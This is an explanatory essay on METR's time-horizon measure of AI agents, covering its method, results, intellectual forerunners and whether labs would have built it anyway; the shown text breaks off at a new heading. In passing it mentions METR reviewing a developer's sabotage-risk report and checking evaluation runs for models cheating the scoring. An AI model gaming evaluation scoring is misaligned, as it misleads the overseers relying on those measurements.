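# Would AI Labs and Forecasters Have Measured Agents by Task Length Without METR?

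## What did METR build, and what would "without METR" mean?

METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that independently tests AI developers' leading models for abilities that could make them dangerous and publishes the results. It started in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team that Beth Barnes led inside the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation, funded by donations, in 2023. Much of its work concerns particular models and companies. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists a pre-release evaluation and risk assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Four METR researchers later spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and in November 2026 METR concluded that AI development there was moving, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, according to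 Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

METR is best known for the time horizon, a measure of AI agents that it published in March 2025. Agents are models that work through many steps with tools such as a command line. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that it will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length means how long a skilled human takes to do the task. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers behind the measure, opens with a typical use of it: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

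AI developers, forecasters and journalists all adopted the measure. It is easy to give a careless answer about whether they would have had something like it anyway, and how soon, because "the METR graph" covers several separate pieces of work and "without METR" could mean several different scenarios.

### From timed humans to a single number

The measurement starts with a set of tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) give examples in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A person takes three seconds to pick the shell script from a list of four file names, nine minutes to find a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and 56 minutes to convert data from one format to another by inferring the rules from examples. The longest example, a thirtyfold speed-up of a program that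 tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

METR then hires qualified contractors to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, with broadly the same instructions and tools that the AI agents get. Each timed attempt is a human baseline. To get a task's length, METR averages the times of the successful attempts only, using the geometric mean, so successes of one hour and four hours make a two-hour task.

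METR then connects each model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages the interaction, and runs it on each task about eight times. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR picks a success threshold that represents human performance. For the eight-hour machine-learning tasks, the threshold is the average score people reached in runs of seven to nine hours.

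That leaves, for each model, a long list of successes and failures against task lengths. Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve to it:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the task length, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The fit gives β and h. β describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half.

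Suppose a model has h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, so that each doubling of task length changes the bracket by one. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than an hour, so the argument of σ is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the predicted success rate is about 77%. A 4-hour task is two doublings longer, so the argument is −1.2 and the rate is about 23%. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. σ reaches 80% at an argument of about 1.39, or 2.3 doublings below an hour, so this model's 80% time horizon is about 12 minutes. The gap between the two horizons is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

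People tend to misread the time horizon in a few ways. It measures how long tasks take humans, not how long an AI can run, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than a human does. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

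METR likens its human baseliners to new hires or freelancers who do not know the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. So a horizon of eight hours represents noticeably less work than an established employee does in a day.

The formula also assumes that difficulty for the AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption, refitted the data, and found that difficulty barely changed across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

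### The 2025 result and its later editions

METR announced the measure in March 2025. The figures here come from the current version of the paper, which was revised to include o3, a model OpenAI released a month after the announcement.

The suite has 170 tasks from three sources. Ninety-seven come from METR's HCAST collection, with lengths from one minute to 30 hours. Seven come from RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems in machine learning, all with a fixed length of eight hours. The remaining 66 are new single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, which METR calls software atomic actions.

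METR timed the tasks using over 800 human baselines totalling 2,529 hours. The baseliners had about five years of relevant experience on average. They succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, from HCAST and RE-Bench, compared with 236 of 249 attempts at the seconds-long ones. METR had no usable human timing for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated their length.

Kwa and colleagues tested 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% time horizon of two seconds, and o3 had one of 110 minutes, which is about 3,300 times as long, or nearly twelve doublings. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The line's slope gave them their main result, that the best models' horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon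 of one working month, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models, so an unusually easy or hard sample of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together but has little effect on the trend. Later outside work by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, supports this. It carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves changed much more.

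One slope may not fit the whole period, and the paper's seven-month doubling time may already have been out of date when it appeared. On models from 2024 alone, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 143 days. They got around 70 days when they applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test whose problems already had time estimates.

METR has had to find longer tasks to keep the measure usable. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks that determined the original result took contractors eight hours or less, and models were increasingly able to complete them. In January 2026, METR released a second edition, Time Horizon 1.1 (2026), which has 228 tasks and raises the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though only 5 of those 31 have human timings. By May 2026 even the larger suite was running short of sufficiently long tasks,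 and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The latest edition, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), dates from 20 November 2026 and presents new evidence on public models. The rest of its title describes those capabilities as harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take humans far longer than the original ones. It also reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Newsroom America gives the doubling time of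 the original plot as four months, which is close to the 143 days for 2024 models and well below the seven months that Kwa and colleagues reported for the whole series.

### Five pieces of work behind one chart

METR's contribution has five parts: the idea of measuring agents by task length, the data on how long tasks take humans, the single fitted number, the series going back to GPT-2, and continued updates by an outside organization. Each part may have a different counterfactual delay, meaning how much later a comparable measure would have come into use without METR. A single estimate for "the METR graph" would hide any differences between these delays.

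The idea of measuring AI abilities in human time predates METR's paper. Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo with proposing it through his notion of t-AGI, a system that beats most experts given time t on most cognitive tasks. They also point to similar concepts in work by Joseph Carlsmith and by Ajeya Cotra, whose "effective horizon length" concerns how much data a model must process to tell whether a change to it helped. Part of what METR added was evidence that human time predicts which tasks are hard for models, which the earlier work could not establish in advance. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of the paper, reports that expert time strongly predicts a model's success. In the paper's data, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in average success rates between tasks.

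The human data are the expensive part. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 2,529 recorded hours come to about $250,000, not counting the cost of recruiting baseliners or writing tasks that a program can score. A large AI company could easily afford that, though a graduate student could not. But the company would need a reason to spend it on timing people when a percentage score is enough to rank models. Cheaper substitutes exist, such as the time estimates in SWE-bench Verified, which came from people judging how long a problem would take rather than from timed work.

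Once the timings and the agent runs exist, fitting the curve is easy. Kwa and colleagues adapted the method from item response theory, a family of methods that psychologists use to score exams. The standard version estimates each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers, and the resulting scores have no natural unit. METR replaced that estimated difficulty with the time humans take, so its score comes out in minutes and hours. This small change to the statistics is probably the main reason a newspaper reader can follow the result. It is also the part of the work that someone else with the same data would have been most likely to think of.

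Extending the series back to GPT-2 took separate work. GPT-2 fails at nearly everything that takes a person a minute, so METR had to write the seconds-long tasks to measure it. OpenAI also no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, so METR tested the closest available replacements. Anyone starting later would have faced the same problem or a worse one, and METR did not re-estimate the pre-2023 models for Time Horizon 1.1. The extra years did not change the slope much, since the trend from 2023 to 2025 without the short tasks agrees with the trend since 2019. But they let the chart show six years of steady growth instead of two, which made the trend much harder to dismiss.

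METR also continued to measure new models. It added results on fifteen occasions between March 2025 and May 2026, covering models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and several Chinese developers. Without these updates, there would have been only the idea and a curve that stopped in early 2025. Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, much of it spent restarting failed runs and checking whether a model has cheated the scoring. METR's coverage has gaps, and it says it lacks the capacity to measure every release. Still, readers can compare rival companies' models on one scale, using results from an organization that sells none of them.

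The estimated delay also depends on what counts as a comparable measure. A fairly strict standard would require a public figure for each model, in units of human working time, at a stated success rate, covering several developers. A looser standard would accept any single score that tracks agents' progress over the years. The looser standard admits more candidates and so shortens the delay, but it drops the conversion into hours of human work that made METR's number distinctive.

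### Three worlds without METR

Counterfactual credit is the part of an outcome that would not have happened, or not as soon or as well, without a given actor. It differs from authorship, because METR did the work regardless of what might have happened elsewhere. Suppose that if METR had never published its measure, an equally good one would have come into use in March 2026. METR's counterfactual credit would then cover people's use of the time horizon in the twelve months before that, along with any later effects of having it early. It would not cover ordinary use since then, because people would have had a substitute.

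"Without METR" could mean at least three things. In the no-paper case, METR exists but does not publish the time-horizon paper. In the no-organisation case, METR never forms and its staff work elsewhere. The no-community case also removes the funders and researchers that METR and several of its rivals drew on.

If METR had not published the paper, it would still have had HCAST and RE-Bench, which it built as benchmarks in their own right, and hundreds of human timings for their tasks. To get the fitted number, someone on its staff, or an outsider with access to the data, would only have needed to plot success against human time and fit a curve. It is hard to believe that this would have taken years.

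In the no-organisation case, those timings would not exist, and nobody could draw the same curve until someone else paid for a set. But the same researchers would still be available. Daniel Ziegler, one of the paper's co-authors, has since moved to Anthropic, and without METR more of his colleagues might have spent those years inside AI companies. They could have built the measure there, perhaps sooner with the companies' money, and perhaps only for internal use.

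The no-community case also removes many of those people and some of the thinking that preceded the data. Cotra, whom Kwa and colleagues cite for a related concept, now works at METR, according to Mother Jones. Someone in academia or at a software company might still have thought of measuring agents by task length independently, since managers have long estimated work in hours. But fewer people would have been looking, and fewer would have had a reason to care how long an AI could work unsupervised.

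So the same piece of arithmetic could have a delay of months in one world and of years in another. The other pieces respond differently again:

| Piece of work | No-paper case | No-organisation case | No-community case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task length as a yardstick | Already in print | Already in print | Possibly missing |
| Human data | HCAST and RE-Bench timings exist | Someone else must collect them | Someone else must collect them, with less reason to |
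| Single fitted number | Easy once someone tries | Waits for the data | Waits for the data and perhaps the idea |
| Series back to GPT-2 | Needs new short tasks | Needs new short tasks and someone interested in old models | The same, with fewer candidates |
| Outside updates | METR could start late | Needs another evaluator | Needs an evaluator from a different background |

Each case also suits a different purpose. The no-paper case is for judging whether a particular paper was worth the time spent on it. The no-organisation case is for a donor judging what METR's existence has achieved, taking into account that its staff would otherwise have done other work. The no-community case is for judging the value of a whole field, and METR can claim only a share of any credit for that.

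## Who proposed judging AI by task length before METR measured it?

People were describing AI's abilities by how long tasks take humans well before METR measured them that way. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher then at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave managers a rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably do it now or in the near future. Like METR, Ng used human time to separate what AI can do from what it can't, but he offered no measurements, and he presented the one-second line as a guide to the AI of the day, not as a limit that would move and could be tracked.

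Of the three forerunners whom METR's paper credits, Cotra, Carlsmith and Ngo, only Ngo proposed something close to the time horizon.

### Cotra's horizon and the cost of training

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how urgently to fund work on AI risk. Her framework treats computation as the main bottleneck, according to a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody could afford that much computation.

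Cotra used effective horizon length in her training estimate. She assumed that a model of a given size needs a certain number of data points, so she had to decide what counts as one. When Daniel Filan interviewed her for the AXRP podcast in 2021, she gave a range of possibilities. A language model predicts a word and gets feedback at once. A model that plays StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it wins or loses. Someone working on a hard maths problem may spend an hour before checking the answer. For an animal under natural selection, one data point takes years, because the only feedback is whether it reproduces.

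The effective horizon length is roughly how long a model has to act before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, meaning seconds of the model's own experience. With some constants left out, her estimate multiplies three quantities:

C = F × H × N

C is the total training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. F is the computation the model uses per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length, and N is the number of data points, which grows with model size.

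Suppose F is 10^16, Cotra's central guess, and the model needs a trillion data points, a number chosen for easy arithmetic. Training takes 10^28 FLOP if each data point takes one second, and 3,600 times as much, or 3.6 × 10^31, if each takes an hour. Cotra's three estimates of this kind ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, and she told Filan that they differed mainly because of the question of what counts as a data point.

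H depends on how long a model must work before it gets useful feedback during training, which can differ a lot from the length of the finished task. One of Cotra's examples was making coffee, which involves walking to the kitchen, putting on the pot, waiting for it to boil and pouring a cup. If the trainers reward only the full cup, the horizon is several minutes. If they reward each correct step, the horizon is shorter, although making coffee takes just as long. In principle, a model could learn from minute-long exercises and then complete eight-hour projects. Its effective horizon length would be about a minute, while its METR time horizon could be eight hours.

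The two quantities are still related. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, used Cotra's idea to explain METR's result. According to its *Beyond The Last Horizon*, companies train models mostly on very short exercises, such as predicting the next word, because these are cheap and easy to grade. They can't give models nearly as much practice at long tasks, such as founding a company. On this account, expensive feedback is one reason for the failures METR measured on long tasks.

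Cotra had almost no data on horizons. The closest thing in the interview was a remark about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and a setting called the discount rate controls how far ahead it looks for them. Cotra said that the settings for Atari games in 2015 implied looking about 7 seconds ahead, and that by 2020 the settings for Dota and StarCraft implied 5 to 10 minutes. Taken literally, that is a doubling every nine to eleven months. But there are only two points, and they are settings researchers chose for training, not measurements of how well any model did.

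Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) provided another input to Cotra's estimate. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, considered four methods, and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, which gives the F of 10^16 above. METR's paper credits both Carlsmith and Cotra with the framework that includes effective horizon length, but the horizon part appears to be Cotra's.

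Effective horizon length didn't become a practical measure. Readers of Cotra's draft found even its units confusing, since she defined it as an amount of data but counted it in seconds. A later review, *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, concluded that the concept was quite hard to use for numerical predictions of training compute, though it might still offer qualitative insight.

Filan also asked Cotra why she had turned to biology instead of plotting what AI could do 50 years ago, 20 years ago and today and drawing a line through the points. She answered that people would argue endlessly about what to put on the vertical axis. She had heard both that AI was a thousand years away because it had automated only 0.1% of jobs, and that it was a couple of years away because it had solved vision, hearing and language. Computation, she said, was at least somewhat more measurable. METR later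 put human working time on the vertical axis. Although Cotra had spent months on a quantity measured in seconds and was looking for a better axis, she didn't suggest working time in that discussion, so the step from her idea to METR's can't have been as obvious as it looks now.

### Ngo's t-AGI

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) proposed a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on how much time humans have to do a task. A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. Ngo argued against treating AGI as a line that a system either has or hasn't crossed.

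A one-second AGI would have to beat people at answering trivia questions, recognising objects in images and telling whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short passage, look up facts, and do simple computer jobs such as blurring an image in Photoshop. A one-hour AGI would have to sit exams, write short articles, and do most tasks in white-collar jobs, such as diagnosing patients or giving legal opinions. The scale continues through a day and a month to a year. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would beat humans at basically everything, because people can almost always split longer projects into shorter parts.

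Ngo placed the systems of early 2023 on the scale by judgement, without running tests. He thought they were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. His reasons for expecting length to matter included the difficulty of staying coherent over time and the extra computation needed to train on long tasks, for which he cited Cotra's report. AI Futures Project calls her report the first discussion of horizons it knows of, but says its own use of the term comes more directly from Ngo.

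When a reader asked how soon AI would work coherently over several days, Ngo suggested that t might increase tenfold every year and a half, which means doubling about every 165 days. His guess fell between the two doubling times METR later measured, 207 days over its whole series and 143 days for models from 2024. He shouldn't get too much credit for this, since he called the guess a very rough ballpark and said that more careful work could persuade him to double or halve it. But the unit, the idea of exponential growth and a plausible rate were all on one public web page almost two years before METR's announcement.

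A commenter on the same page, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, expected t to grow slowly at first and then faster as AI sped up AI research. He wrote that he and Ngo would both be very interested in measuring this growth, because Ngo would want to project a steady rate and he would want to guess how much time was left.

### Are tasks of the same length equally hard?

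The main objection in the comments was that tasks that take people the same amount of time can involve very different kinds of work. A commenter, whom another reader identifies as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, compared two tasks that each take a person a month. One was summarising a 10,000-page book, which he thought AI might do soon if it couldn't already. The other was original research on a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. He had done such work himself, spending a month or two building up concepts that existed nowhere on the internet, and he thought language models would never manage this without new algorithms.

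Ngo replied that he didn't expect AI to become able to do all one-month tasks at once, only at times closer together than someone would predict without his framework. He also doubted that the book summary was as easy as it sounded, because an expert given a month would produce something much better than a passable summary.

METR's data on software tasks partly support each of them, because the time a task takes a human predicts most, but not all, of the difference in difficulty between tasks. The data can't settle the lidar example, because METR's tasks are all scored automatically and none in its paper takes a person longer than 30 hours.

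Byrnes also worried about what the human already knows. A chess grandmaster can look at a board for one second and find a move that would crush GPT-4, but only after years of study. He suggested comparing AI with a person who knows only what appears many times on the internet. Ngo thought such cases relied on cherry-picked questions. Anyone who times people has to decide how much those people may know in advance. The large gap between METR's contractors and its own engineers shows how much that choice affects the result.

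A third commenter asked how to classify a system that matches experts given one second on some tasks and experts given a day on others. Ngo's definition covers this case because it refers to most cognitive tasks, but applying it would require listing the cognitive tasks and drawing a fair sample. In reply, another reader suggested pointing to a clear procedure for doing that. Without one, t-AGI was useful for discussing AI but was a poor way to measure it.

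### The idea inside OpenAI

Ngo evidently worked at OpenAI when he wrote the post, because he said his predictions were not based on "any OpenAI-specific information", a disclaimer only someone with access to such information would need. He also wrote that he had formulated the framework two years earlier but had never shared it widely. So someone at a leading AI company was thinking about task length by 2023, although there is no sign in the post that OpenAI used the idea.

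Cotra's work also had links to OpenAI. She wrote that her report emerged from discussions with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, was then a research leader at OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* lists Christiano as an OpenAI researcher at that time. Cotra stressed that her conclusions were her own, and it isn't clear whether either man contributed to the idea of effective horizon length.

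OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon put the idea in plainer words. He told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that systems like GPT-4 were good at tasks but not at jobs, as The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thinks AI will bring lots of great new jobs* reports. He did not mention task lengths there, but he did in June at an event in India, which Mollman (2023) covered in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says A.I. tools are ‘very good at doing tasks’*. Altman said that a programmer with AI tools was now managing a team of extremely junior developers who could each do only a one-minute task at a time. He said the tools would someday do ten-minute tasks, and then hour-long ones.

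Unlike Ng's rule, Altman's version has a limit that rises, and it agrees with Ngo's estimate of where AI stood that spring. Altman may have got it from Ngo, from others at OpenAI or from his own experience, but his remarks don't show which.

Altman returned to the subject in March 2024 on Lex Fridman's podcast, where he suggested thinking about what share of the economy's five-second, five-minute, five-hour and perhaps five-day tasks AI could do. This is close to METR's curve of success against task length, but it covers the whole economy instead of a set of software tasks. Altman gave no figures. He was also modest about longer work. In Fridman's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he says it is magical when GPT-4 breaks a longer task into steps and carries out some of them, but that this worked "not very often".

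In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner instead converted the number of tokens (word fragments) a model produces into the time he would need to do that much thinking himself. He equated a few hundred tokens with a few minutes of his work, and millions with several months. This measure uses human time as a unit, but it describes how long a model can usefully think, not which tasks it completes. Like Altman and Ngo, Aschenbrenner presented no test results by task length.

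### What METR changed

Kwa and colleagues at METR extrapolated their trend to a one-month horizon partly because Ngo had written that a one-month AGI could write large software applications, found startups and make new scientific discoveries. They also thank Cotra for comments on a draft.

To measure t-AGI, METR had to narrow it. Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks, but METR used software and research tasks, and it warns in its paper that a one-month horizon on these is not the same as a one-month AGI. METR checked only whether an agent reached a threshold that a program could verify, whereas Ngo compared the quality of AI work with that of experts, which requires a judge. METR's main figure also requires success only half the time, while a t-AGI has to beat most experts.

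Soon afterwards, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reviewed the result in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) and called the idea "novel and interesting". This is compatible with METR's acknowledgement of its forerunners, because Ord was praising the measurement of improvement over time through horizons at a chosen success rate, and Ng, Ngo and Altman had not specified a success rate. Ord welcomed the measure because forecasters had lacked a good vertical axis, which was Cotra's old complaint. He also shared some of Byrnes's doubts. Human time can't explain everything about AI progress, because AI fails at some spatial puzzles that people solve in moments, yet takes almost no time over rote mathematics that can take people very long.

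Ord's paper is also a good example of what the data allowed people to do that the bare idea did not. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work in a task. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the 50% time horizon, which acts as a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR had measured 15, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

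The same formula fits humans less well. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate predicts about 0.4% success, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the formula's value at 6 hours, so the gap is even wider than he thought. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, which would support Ngo's view that AI has particular trouble staying coherent over time. Or the curve may mix strong and weak baseliners, since the strong ones make up more of the successes on long tasks. Ord left this question open, and nobody could have argued it with numbers before METR's data.

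### Why did it take almost two years?

Ngo's post appeared in the spring of 2023 and METR's paper in March 2025. In between, neither Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a 2023 forecasting method, nor the AI companies' own benchmarks produced a series of measurements in human working time.

Part of the explanation is that models in 2023 could complete few long tasks. According to AI Futures Project's description of METR's later measurements, GPT-4 had an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person about a minute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two years later, had the same chance on tasks that take fifteen minutes. In 2023, models would have failed most hour-long tasks, and few people would have paid skilled engineers to do the same tasks for comparison.

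This can't be the whole explanation, though. Someone could have measured GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 in 2023 on tasks lasting from seconds to a few minutes, using few resources. METR's own employees made the 249 attempts needed for its short tasks, and most attempts lasted only seconds. The main technical obstacle was that METR's normal timing setup added seconds or even tens of seconds to each attempt, so its staff built a web application to time them properly. A small team could have done all of that when Ngo's post came out. The resulting chart would have shown models getting better at quiz-like questions, which has less obvious importance for jobs or safety.

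Longer tasks took a lot of money and work, and METR finished them late. It published RE-Bench in November 2024 and listed HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) as forthcoming in 2025. The time-horizon paper came only four months after RE-Bench, so the long wait was probably more for the tasks and timings than for the final calculation. It is harder to tell how much Ngo's idea influenced METR's decision to collect timings. Kwa and colleagues say they consulted his post in March 2024. Unless that date is a typo, someone at METR was reading it a year before the paper.

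Ngo's readers treated t-AGI as a tool for forecasting and debate. He had asked for dates and further predictions, and they responded by setting up prediction markets on his forecasts for the end of 2025. Most of them had no tasks, contractors or model-testing software, which they would have needed to measure models this way.

METR deserves very little counterfactual credit for the idea alone. Others had made it public without METR's help, so it would have appeared no later in either the no-paper or the no-organisation case. It would probably have existed in some form even in the no-community case. That case removes the circles Ngo and Cotra belonged to, but Ng wasn't part of them, and Altman might well have talked about one-minute tasks without them.

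The same history should make people more cautious about assuming that someone would soon have measured this without METR. By mid-2023, an OpenAI researcher and OpenAI's chief executive had both described AI progress in terms of task length. The company could have paid for METR's human timings many times over, but it had not published a series of task-length measurements by the time METR did.

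## Would the frontier labs have built the measure themselves?

OpenAI could have made a rough version of METR's measure without timing anyone. In August 2024, seven months before METR's announcement, it released 500 coding problems with estimates of how long each would take a software developer. The other frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models) were also testing agents, and Anthropic's safety policy already included a figure in hours of human work. The labs had most of what they needed to build the measure, but it is less clear that they had a reason to build it and publish the result.

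### What the labs counted before March 2025

OpenAI's 500 problems come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the project's code and a description of the issue, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities in its models, but found that many of the problems were vague or had tests that rejected correct answers.

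OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI worked with 93 developers to screen 1,699 problems, with three developers checking each one. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the problems and chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. The developers also estimated how long someone would need to work out and write each fix. They put 196 of the 500 at under 15 minutes and 45 at over an hour, leaving 259 in between.

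OpenAI also grouped GPT-4o's results by these estimates and plotted the share of problems it solved in each time range. GPT-4o's best score had risen from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on the new dataset, and OpenAI wanted to check whether the increase came only from removing hard problems. If so, GPT-4o's success rate within each time range would have stayed the same. The rate rose, which suggested that many of the removed problems had been impossible, not just long. So OpenAI had a plot of success against human time in August 2024, but it used the plot to check a benchmark, and its headline figure for GPT-4o was the percentage of problems solved.

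OpenAI's next two agentic benchmarks used units other than task length. MLE-bench, from October 2024, scores agents by how often they do well enough to earn a medal in 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build machine-learning models. SWE-Lancer, from February 2025, scores them in money on 1,400 freelance software jobs from the website Upwork. Kwa and colleagues put the jobs' real payouts at over $1 million in total.

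Longer jobs usually pay more, so dollars are a rough proxy for hours, but total earnings also depend on how many jobs are in the set. A model that earns $300,000 from all of SWE-Lancer would earn about $150,000 from a random half of it, while its time horizon would be about the same on either. SWE-Lancer measured models in dollars a month before METR's announcement, which suggests that people at OpenAI were looking for a unit that outsiders would understand.

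Google DeepMind took a different approach in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues published in March 2024. To test whether an agent could spread copies of itself, they broke tasks into milestones, counted how many the agent reached, and estimated how much expert help it would need with the rest.

Anthropic came closest to METR's unit. In October 2024, it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. The new version called for further testing of any model that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic set this threshold five months before METR published a measurement of models by task length. But Anthropic only needed to know whether its latest model had passed the threshold, not where earlier models stood.

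It's also doubtful whether Anthropic would have chosen hours without METR. When Anthropic published the original policy in 2023, it thanked ARC Evals, the team that became METR, for help with its commitments, especially on tests of autonomy. So the checkpoint is good evidence about what would have happened without METR's paper, but weak evidence about what would have happened without METR itself. The same may be true of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI credits a Tao Lin with first pointing out many of SWE-bench's flaws, and METR's time-horizon paper lists an author of the same name.

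### The chart OpenAI could have drawn

Turning SWE-bench Verified into a time-horizon chart takes little work. Someone has to assign a representative length to each of the benchmark's time ranges, count how often each model solves the problems in that range, and fit METR's logistic curve. Kwa and colleagues did this with published results for late 2023 through 2024 and got a doubling time of 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks.

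METR's researchers suspected that the time estimates explained part of the difference. OpenAI's developers had estimated times for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors took longer than those estimates, especially on the easiest problems.

Errors of that kind make growth look too fast. Suppose the best model's horizon is 20 minutes in contractors' time, and a year later the best model's horizon is 80 minutes. The horizon has doubled twice, or once every six months. If the developers had estimated 5 minutes for the 20-minute problems but were right about the 80-minute ones, the first model's horizon would come out at 5 minutes. The horizon would then appear to have doubled four times, or once every three months.

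This would have mattered a lot for forecasts. A model with a one-hour horizon needs about 7.4 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours. Counting from March 2025, it would get there in August 2026 at 70 days per doubling, in early 2028 at 143 days, and in the spring of 2029 at METR's long-run rate of 207 days. Someone relying on SWE-bench Verified could have had a chart before METR did and used it to predict that models would complete month-long tasks by the summer of 2026. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents were still failing at most research tasks of four to eight hours.

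OpenAI didn't really have seven months to find the trend, either. The growth that Kwa and colleagues found continued to the end of 2024, so anyone drawing the chart in August would have had only the first part of it. Scores also depended on the scaffold. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of the same problems, depending on which scaffold was used. A chart of each model's best published score would have mixed progress in models with progress in scaffolds.

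The chart would also have run out of long tasks quickly. Epoch AI notes that experienced engineers could complete around 90% of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified in under an hour. Any horizon above an hour would therefore depend on the few dozen remaining problems, and o3's horizon was already well past an hour in the spring of 2025. OpenAI has since dropped the benchmark entirely, as it announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. A lab that wanted to continue the series would have needed longer tasks, an expensive problem that METR has had all along.

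OpenAI released the developers' estimates for anyone to download, so other groups could have drawn the chart too. When OpenAI updated its announcement in February 2025, it still broke down results by time only for GPT-4o, and one model isn't enough to show a trend.

### Means and motive

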